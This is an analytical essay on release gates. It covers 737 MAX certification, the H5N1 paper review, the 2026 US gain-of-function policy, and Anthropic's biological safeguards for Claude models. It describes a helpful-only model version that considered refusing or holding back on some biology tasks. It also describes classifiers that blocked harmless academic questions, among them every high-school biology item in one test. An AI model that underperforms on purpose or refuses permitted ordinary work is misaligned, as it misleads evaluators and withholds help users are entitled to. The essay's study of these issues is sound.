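### Two crashes and a risk estimate

On 28 October 2018 a faulty replacement sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the movement and told the crew how to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the cut-off switches in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff with 189 people on board.

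The FAA issued an emergency order on 7 November telling crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The order did not name MCAS. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a permanent fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle an unwanted MCAS activation correctly. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

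The House committee accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety. The size of the short-term risk helps explain why officials tolerated it. If the 15 estimated crashes are spread evenly over the 4,800 aircraft in the forecast, each flying for 30 years, the rate is about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. Only about 350 MAXs were in service, so the estimate implied a 1% or 2% chance that another would crash in the next five months.

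On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines flight left Addis Ababa, and MCAS activated four times. The crew cut power to the stabilizer, as the order instructed, but could not move it by hand and switched the power back on. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Two crashes from the same cause in 22 months of service suggest that far fewer than 99 crews in 100 could cope, although a single crash could not have refuted the estimate that only 1% would fail.

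China grounded the MAX the next day and European regulators followed. The FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe before it was certified, but once it was in service, the FAA in practice expected those who wanted it grounded to show that it was dangerous. Information also continued to reach the agency late. Boeing discovered in 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAXs, and it told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

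Critics of the airlines pointed to poor maintenance and to Lion Air's weak safety record. Poor maintenance may explain why a sensor failed, but not why one failed sensor could bring down an airliner.

### Did Boeing and the FAA follow the rules?

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supports them. It found that they had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked well for separate changes. But the rule did not require an analysis of how all the changes interacted across the aircraft, or of their combined effect on the crew.

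But the panel also found that some methods for dealing with these problems existed at the time, and that Boeing and the FAA applied them only partly or not at all. Some FAA guidance was out of date, including its guidance on how quickly pilots react. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote in his covering letter that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". The House committee went further and called the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed".

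Hart's letter also gives a reason to hesitate before condemning the whole certification system. Worldwide, airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than a decade. A process with that record clearly catches most faults, but it was weak at assessing software that acts on its own and interacts with other systems and with people.

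Boeing responded to the House report by saying it had learned hard lessons from its mistakes, and the FAA said it would work with the committee on improvements. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, had already conceded that the decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash had not achieved the needed result.

### The 2020 act and the MAX in 2026

The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a review of the new software by a group of experts who had not worked on the original approval. When the FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, it required the simulator training that Boeing had worked to avoid.

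A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command, explain how it can fail, and report changes as the design develops. The FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA also approves each member of a manufacturer's unit. The act forbids managers from interfering with the members' work.

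The later variants had to be certified under these stricter conditions. The FAA certified the small MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). On 20 October, it certified the MAX 10, the largest variant. The MAX 10 is the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the act, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

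The act originally gave Boeing two years to certify its two remaining MAX variants, after which they would have needed a modern crew-alerting system. Neither was ready in time, and in December 2022, once the commercial cost of enforcing the deadline had become clear, Congress waived the requirement for both. In return, it ordered other improvements for the whole MAX fleet. By October 2029, existing aircraft must have a system to deal with erroneous angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

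Stricter review also took time. In 2020 Boeing expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023, and it now expects 2027, according to KSL's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*. Customers are waiting for 1,555 MAX 10s. The act does not account for all of the delay, because Boeing also had to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat.

The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the authority of Boeing's unit for three years. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAXs in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the company and the agency issued them in alternating weeks. After eight months in which both found comparable production quality, Boeing regained full responsibility in July 2026. This was a sensible way to test whether Boeing builds aircraft to the approved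 design, but it did not test whether Boeing would report a flaw in the design itself.

The FAA is now under pressure to certify aircraft faster. In June 2026 it proposed writing frequently used approvals into its general standards for airliners, which could save paperwork without reducing testing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). In October the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification and cited foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). Competition from Airbus had earlier pushed Boeing towards re-engining the 737 as the MAX.

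### When a product changes after its test

The version of MCAS that went into service was different from the one that had passed assessment. AI models are easier to change than aircraft, often within days, and retesting everything after every change would be impractical. A release gate therefore needs a rule for which changes require a new assessment.

A rule that applies to each change separately can fail in the way the Changed Product Rule did. Suppose a developer treats an uplift of 25 percentage points as dangerous and measures 12 points in its model. Its policy requires a new trial after any update that is likely to add five points or more. Five updates then add three points each. None triggers a trial, yet the model now gives an uplift of 27 points. If the developer compared each update with the version it last tested, the second update would trigger a new trial, because the expected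 uplift would be 18 points, six more than in the tested version.

The panel recommended that the FAA evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, and put more effort into the changes that matter more. For a model released with safeguards, the equivalent is to test the model, its tools and its classifiers together, in the form users will get.

Such a rule still depends on someone reporting the change. An outside tester has to rely on the developer to say which version it received, which safeguards were switched on, and how the model has changed since. FAA-style testing of AI, which Anthropic has proposed, would have the same weakness unless the testers could inspect training records and the released version. They could also repeat a random sample of the developer's evaluations, much as the FAA and Boeing took alternate weeks. That would expose careless or dishonest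 results on those tests, but not a capability or change that nobody had told the testers to look for.

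## Pathogen research: the H5N1 papers and US review of dangerous experiments

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes, but nobody can recall a scientific result once people have read it. Biologists and US officials faced this problem in 2011, when two teams wanted to publish studies of how bird flu might come to spread among people. The government has since tried to review experiments before they begin instead of waiting for the finished paper, but it has struggled to settle who decides which experiments need review.

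### The request to withhold details

H5N1 is a bird flu that is very dangerous to people but rarely infects them and doesn't spread easily between them. In 2011 it was unclear whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. Two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that it could, by making viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

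The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that someone could use to repeat the work and do harm. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, agreed and passed the recommendations on to the authors and journals. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) describes them as non-binding. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that board members knew of no earlier request like it in the life sciences.

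Under the planned conditional release, everyone would learn that bird flu could become more dangerous, but only researchers and health officials with a legitimate need would get the details, through a secure channel. Trusted access to an AI model works on the same principle. The secure channel for the H5N1 details did not exist yet, and the government said only that it was working on one.

### The reversal of March 2012

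At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and they then revised both papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors, heard from flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further corrections.

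NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides, which differed mainly on a question of fact. The majority believed that the viruses in the revised papers were not both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, and that the papers therefore would not help anyone cause harm soon. The minority believed that Fouchier's viruses were both, and that his paper gave a potential attacker immediate help.

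The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority cited new evidence from the field that knowing the mutations could help officials monitor wild viruses and choose vaccine strains. It also worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, so the mutations could distract officials from more important changes. It added that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

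The board's rule for unclear cases was to support publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm in the near term, or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to withhold a paper. If the burden had been on those who wanted to publish, the same 12–6 split could have been grounds to wait.

The case for withholding details was also weaker because no secure channel existed for sharing them with health officials who could use them. A journal that kept the details from attackers would also keep them from those officials. The board still saw a "critical need" for such a channel, but setting one up raised difficult legal questions.

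Waiting was worthwhile even though the board changed its mind and lifted its hold in March. Publication in December could not have been undone, and the researchers used the three months to clarify what their viruses could do. Publishing an AI model's weights is also irreversible, so the same argument applies. But a hold on a finished study is hard to maintain for long, because a single leak would end it, and two laboratories and two journals already had the details.

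In April 2012, NIH director Francis Collins endorsed publication of both H5N1 studies. The Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. Both studies came out that year. The two governments had each been able to delay the Dutch paper, but they could not restrict who read it once it was in print.

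The board complained that the review had come too late. It wrote that scientists and officials should identify such problems early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. The viruses already existed when the board saw the papers, so withholding the methods could make the viruses harder to reproduce but could not prevent an accident in the laboratories that had made them.

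### Moving the gate before the experiment

On 29 March 2012 the US government issued a policy that required federal agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The reviews were meant to identify "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

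Accidents in 2014 added to the worry. Staff at one federal laboratory mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another, and researchers at the FDA found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. That autumn the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office.

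In 2017 HHS introduced a permanent four-step review, widely known as P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight). It covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are microbes that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful and that would probably spread out of control and make many people seriously ill.

1. The agency that was considering a grant decided whether the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen.
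2. If so, it referred the proposal to a review group of HHS officials.
3. The group assessed the proposal against eight criteria and made a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decided whether to pay for the work and on what conditions. It did not have to follow the recommendation.

Four of the criteria concerned the experiment. The science had to be sound, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, the benefits had to justify the risks, and no safer available method could answer the question equally well. The other four concerned the laboratory's ability to work safely and handle accidents, the plan for communicating results, continuing oversight through the grant, and ethics. Most of the eight criteria call for judgment, and none sets a numerical threshold. The safer-method criterion is the easiest to apply because reviewers can name the alternative.

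By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. NIH had first funded two of the projects in 2013 and stopped them during the pause. The group cleared both in 2018, and NIH added reporting requirements on its advice. The group also found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

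Three reviews in about five years is far fewer than the 21 projects the pause covered. The drop alone doesn't show that agencies were avoiding the review, because the pause had a wider scope and some scientists may have stopped proposing such work. But HHS could not rule out avoidance, because its review group saw only the proposals that funding agencies chose to refer.

### How research could stay outside the review

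GAO found that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told its auditors that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Under the second reading, almost no experiment would qualify, because scientists seldom know beforehand what an experiment will produce. HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria clear enough, although the NIH institute that had referred all three proposals had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

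The referral rule also created a conflict of interest. Sending a proposal to HHS meant more work and delay for an agency that already thought the research was worth funding. An official could avoid both by concluding, even in good faith, that the research fell outside the definition.

A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research group that studied coronaviruses in bats, illustrates how this could happen. NIH decided that the grant fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and because it did not expect the experiments to make them more harmful or transmissible in humans. In the grant's second year, the group reported that it had built hybrid viruses resembling SARS. NIH considered this a risk and required the work to stop if the hybrids outgrew the parent virus by more than a set amount.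 It handled all this through ordinary grant management, so the HHS group never assessed the research, which shows how much depended on one agency's prediction. Some people suspect that laboratory work caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. NIH's decision about this grant does not settle that dispute.

A list of named pathogens leaves less room for interpretation, but it quickly goes out of date. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates listed pathogens, even in privately funded laboratories. In November 2021, it added certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to its list after an official at a research institution volunteered that such work was planned. A year later, Boston University researchers reported a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains. The new rule did not cover it because it contained no material from the original SARS virus.

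The 2017 framework did not apply to privately funded research. White House officials could not tell GAO how much private work of this kind was going on. GAO warned that an accident could come from "unknown actors in unknown locations".

Outsiders also had difficulty checking the reviews that did take place. HHS did not name the members of its review group, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research, and it did not explain how the group applied the criteria. GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish what it safely could about the reviews. HHS neither accepted nor rejected either recommendation. A later GAO review found that HHS still did not routinely publish key details about risks and precautions, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*.

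AI developers have similar discretion when their policies require full testing only for models they judge to be much more capable than earlier ones. A precise threshold for dangerous ability has little effect if the developer can decide that a model doesn't need full testing.

### The ban of 2026

A 2024 federal policy brought dual-use research and enhanced pathogens under one set of rules. It was still mostly based on lists, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a stricter policy. The government issued that policy in July 2026, replacing the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 (United States Government, 2026).

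The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent. The ban covers research that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by overwhelming hospitals. Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

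Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can still get funding after a review.

| | H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | HHS framework, 2017 | Federal policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of review | After the experiments, before publication | Before funding | Before funding, then at least once a year |
| Who decides that a review is needed | Government officials | The funding agency | The researcher first, then the institution and the funding agency |
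| Who reviews | An independent advisory board | A group of HHS officials | One independent body for the whole government |
| Force of the result | Non-binding | Non-binding | A recommendation to the funding agency, which may not fund banned work |

The policy addresses some of GAO's complaints. Research has "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. A researcher can no longer avoid review by arguing that a bad outcome is uncertain. The review body must also name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. But the policy doesn't define the "substantial risk" that separates banned research from research that needs a review.

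Researchers must now state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and their institution must certify the answer. The funding agency checks it, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. At that maximum rate, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four wrong answers will be audited. A researcher or institution that gives a wrong answer can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. This improves on the earlier system, in which nobody outside the funding agency looked at proposals the agency had not referred. It will work only if the review body carries out the audits and is willing to overrule researchers who know the experiment better.

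The new system was still unfinished in late 2026. The government had until 18 October to set up the review body. The policy gives two deadlines for guidance from the funding agencies, 17 November 2026 (120 days) in one place and 16 January 2027 (180 days) in another. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

### What broad criteria stop

Many researchers object that such broad rules stop useful work that poses little danger. About 40 projects had been on hold since 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so an accident would be unlikely to start a sudden pandemic. Officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University,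 said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long called for stricter oversight of risky pathogen research, but warned that the policy could be too strict or too lax. The policy's wording supports his warning. The opening section states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", yet a footnote to the definition of banned research tells readers to weigh the research's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm. One official could use that footnote to approve an experiment that another would ban.

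Broad rules can also hinder work during an emergency. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told GAO that they had kept the COVID-19 virus off the list of select agents for this reason. Listing it would have required laboratories to report every positive patient sample, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have done the work needed to develop treatments. The law allowed exemptions for at most 60 days, but the pandemic lasted years. The 2026 policy provides for faster reviews in emergencies, with a target of 30 days.

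People also disagree about how much useful research a ban would stop. In 2023 GAO wrote that this type of research had led to flu vaccines. In a later review, it found that the work had improved scientists' understanding of how viruses evolve and spread, but that experts disagreed about whether the most dangerous experiments had directly contributed to any vaccine or treatment. The tuberculosis and antibody projects are therefore the researchers' stronger examples, and their benefits don't have to be large to outweigh a very small risk of a pandemic.

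Both complaints can be true. A vague rule can deter cautious scientists, who fear losing five years of funding, from harmless work and still let a careless or overconfident scientist declare a dangerous project safe. A broader definition doesn't fix the second problem, but audits might, as might a rule that lets the review body examine any proposal it chooses.

Some research falls outside the policy. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report their privately funded gain-of-function work, but the government only encourages others to adopt similar controls. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that banning all such research would take new legislation. The policy also permits purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organization that the government has listed as a concern. The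 rules apply once a researcher proposes to make the agent in a laboratory, so they don't limit the release of an AI model that could help design it.

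## Anthropic's biological gate, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic writes the rules for its biological gate and decides whether a model passes. It first applied its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic planned six measures against misuse: classifiers that check conversations as they happen, monitoring afterwards, access controls, payments to people who find ways around the safeguards, intelligence about likely attackers, and rapid repairs. ASL-3 also included tighter security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

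Anthropic called the decision precautionary. It had not shown that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a weapon, but the model's improved test results meant that the company could no longer rule this out.

### Epoch AI's criticism of the Opus 4 evidence

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared the biological tests of eight developers. Anthropic reported the most, with ten evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Epoch AI found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

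Epoch AI was less convinced that the tests could establish much. About 40% of Anthropic's tests were question sets, and models had come close to the maximum score on most public question sets since early 2023. Epoch AI considered a low score on such a set more informative than a high one.

Anthropic's more realistic tests were hard to interpret because it published so little about them. In one trial, people who had only the internet averaged 25% on a planning task, and Anthropic set the danger threshold for total uplift at five times the baseline, which, taken literally, requires a score of 125%. The scale may have run past 100%, but Anthropic published neither the scale nor the marking scheme. Withholding details can keep dangerous information from attackers, but Epoch AI doubted that this explained all the gaps, since knowing the range of a score would help an attacker very little.

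The tests also barely covered hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment, which sceptics think are hard to acquire and therefore major obstacles to a biological attack. Epoch AI suspected that some sceptics exaggerate the importance of manual skill, but thought that only trials in real laboratories could show how much it matters.

Epoch AI still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. The evidence did not show that Opus 4 could help amateurs make a weapon, but it made this plausible, which was enough under a strict burden of proof for safety. Weak tests are a bigger problem later, when a developer has already assumed the lower level of danger and needs to know how much more dangerous its next model is.

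### How the review of Mythos 5 began, and who decided

Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, from general release because it was much more capable than earlier models. On 9 June 2026 the company released Mythos 5, its most capable model yet, to a small number of vetted partners, and offered the same model with extra safeguards to the public as Claude Fable 5. The company explained the decision in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

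Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A second trigger, quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model used only internally falls within the policy. The article argues that Anthropic failed to publish one for Mythos when the policy required it. Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgment of the model, but that judgment was easy for Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not dispute that it was more capable than any model it had trained before.

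Anthropic's specialists write up the test results, and colleagues comment on them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision. Outside testers contribute evidence but do not make the decision.

### The tests and their benchmarks

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with experts, with teams of volunteers and with automated tasks. For some tests it stated a benchmark in advance.

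| Evaluation | Size | Preset benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming in biology and chemistry | Internal and external expert panels | None stated | Help at or near a specialist's level in some areas |
| Scenario trial | Five teams of three | None stated | Moderate to high help on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Chemistry trial | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | None stated | Mostly moderate help |
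| Tabletop exercise | Six teams of two | None stated | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Long virology tasks | Two tasks | 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | One question set | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Screening of DNA orders | Ten targets | Success on all ten for "low concern" | Two of ten |
| RNA sequence test | Eight runs, compared with 57 people | Average above the 75th percentile of people, then above the best person | Above the first |
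| Virus-shell test | 1,000 sequences, eight runs in each condition | Better than an existing protein model | Better |

Only the automated tests had preset benchmarks. Anthropic treats a score above a benchmark as "notable" and weighs it with everything else, so no single result would have stopped the release. Anthropic relied mostly on the human tests to judge the upper threshold, but it did not say in advance what result on those tests would have changed its mind.

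The two virology tasks show why a benchmark can mislead. In each, the model works through a long assignment with software tools, and a marking scheme gives credit for each step. On the first task, Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview (0.81) and the older Claude Opus 4.7 (0.82), both of which had passed. Anthropic read the answers and found that Mythos 5's were shorter and often left out small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. If this plausible explanation is right, a model can fall below the passing score by writing less.

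The image questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, a question set by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Epoch AI considers it more informative than other question sets because it targets practical know-how that virologists rarely write down. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview both scored two and a half times as much, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also scored far above the experts. The benchmark no longer helps to distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

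Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies, helped with the two sequence tests. In the first, people and models received RNA sequences and their scores, but nobody told them what the scores measured. They had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018 Dyno has given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5's average passed the 75th percentile of this group on design and the 90th on prediction. In one of its eight attempts, it designed a better sequence than any of the 57 people had.

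The second test used harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. Its score was the chance that it would rank a working variant above a faulty one. Every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had passed the benchmark, so Anthropic compared how the models handled training data from a related virus. The data made the older models' predictions worse but not Mythos 5's, and Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

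### The human trials

The red-teamers included biological defence specialists from the consultancy Deloitte. Two biology experts rated Mythos 5 as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist, and several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do. They also found serious weaknesses. The model tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and it made errors that would have ruined a project if uncaught. It sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

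In the scenario trial, each team had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams worked on a hypothetical attack with the model's help, and outside experts graded the results. The teams reported moderate to high uplift. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so the estimate depends on what participants thought they could have done without the model, which people are not good at judging.

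The chemistry trial did have a comparison group, but of only three people. For the difference to pass a conventional statistical test at the 5% level, the chemists with the model would have had to outscore the comparison group in at least 19 of the 21 possible one-to-one pairings. Anthropic called the uplift significant but summarized it in words, without individual scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the groups were.

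The tabletop exercise produced the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2. Six teams, each made up of a biologist and a language-model expert, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, including two world-leading experts on the disease in question. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the general teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

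Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which bears directly on CB-2 because that threshold is about replacing rare experts. But the result could easily be luck, since general teams would take the top two places one time in five if the six teams were ranked at random. There were also no teams without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would normally have been on this task. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is weak evidence for either side.

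Anthropic ran the red teaming, uplift trials and virology tests on an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. This adds some uncertainty because Anthropic did not directly compare that version's performance with the final model's, though it expected them to be similar. The helpful-only version also considered refusing or holding back on a small share of the biology tasks, but Anthropic thought this had little effect on its conclusions.

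### Why Anthropic counted only one threshold as crossed

Anthropic began by assuming that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, because it had been unable to rule this out for earlier, weaker models. Anthropic would have needed compelling evidence to conclude otherwise, but the red teaming suggested that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold but below it, for two main reasons. The model was good at combining and extending published knowledge but rarely came up with an approach that reviewers considered new, and the experts had to separate its promising ideas from its speculation. It also had poor strategic judgment, tending to accept the user's plan, underestimate how errors add up over a long project, and promise more than it could deliver. A team that relied on the model in place of a world-leading expert would probably go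 wrong without noticing.

Some of Anthropic's other reasons are less convincing. It observed that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and repeated attempts. This is more reassuring about a lone amateur than about the well-resourced team that CB-2 concerns, which could hire people with those skills. Anthropic also noted that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, but laboratory tests could as easily have revealed a strength as a weakness. The company itself expected better software and prompting to fix some of the model's faults, such as invented citations.

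Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed either threshold. It treated that doubt as enough to place the model above the lower threshold but not the upper one, even though it called its judgment about the upper one much less clear than for earlier models.

The consequences of each answer may help explain the difference. ASL-3 safeguards were already running, so counting CB-1 as crossed changed little. Anthropic was less well prepared for the attackers that CB-2 concerns. It conceded that a highly capable state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Crossing CB-2 would not have forced the company to stop, because in February it had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. But it would have had to explain why it was releasing a model whose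 protections it did not fully trust against those attackers.

The change to CB-2's wording two weeks before the release also mattered. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers make novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold.

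In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI blogger thezvi (2026) considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that route. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects developers to move a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the model is technically below but obviously risky. The second prediction fits Mythos 5, because Anthropic added safeguards against novel weapons that its formal decision didn't require. This made the release safer, but it also means that outsiders can't predict Anthropic's next decision from its policy.

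### One model, two releases

Fable 5 has two layers of biological classifiers. The older ASL-3 classifiers, which Anthropic also runs on its other recent leading models, block help with known weapons. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains that Anthropic designed them to stop long, complete workflows that could lead to a catastrophe and to allow general scientific discussion. The new classifiers are much broader and restrict access to advanced biological research as a whole.

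When a new classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Claude Opus 5. Companies that build software on Fable 5 receive a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have the older model answer.

Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. Its first users were partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for organizations that defend important software. The company said it would also give vetted biologists access for specific beneficial uses. The gate's outcome was therefore a conditional release, with conditions that varied by user. In a separate decision, the US government later suspended Fable 5 under export controls.

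The split release does nothing to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic judged that the states in question were not prioritizing such thefts, and that the risk was no higher than for other models on the market. In the second argument, Anthropic measured risk against competitors' models, the practice that Stelling and colleagues warned about.

### Blocked schoolwork and research

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions, while the company was promoting the model for drug discovery.

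An independent tester gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, and the model's classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked every question in high-school biology but only 73% of those in virology, the more sensitive subject. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and covered only one version of a classifier that Anthropic can change at any time, but the results fit the company's description of the launch.

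In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defended the broad block by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers therefore got the model sooner, while the block mostly affected biologists.

The classifier follows a written set of rules about which requests to allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules with advice from experts, retrained the classifier, and introduced the new version on 7 August 2026. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development.

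Anthropic gave captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of why the remaining requests are difficult. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the early steps of such a project cannot easily distinguish drug development from work on a poison. The 85% measures how many false holds Anthropic removed. The company said that the new version still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now misses more of them.

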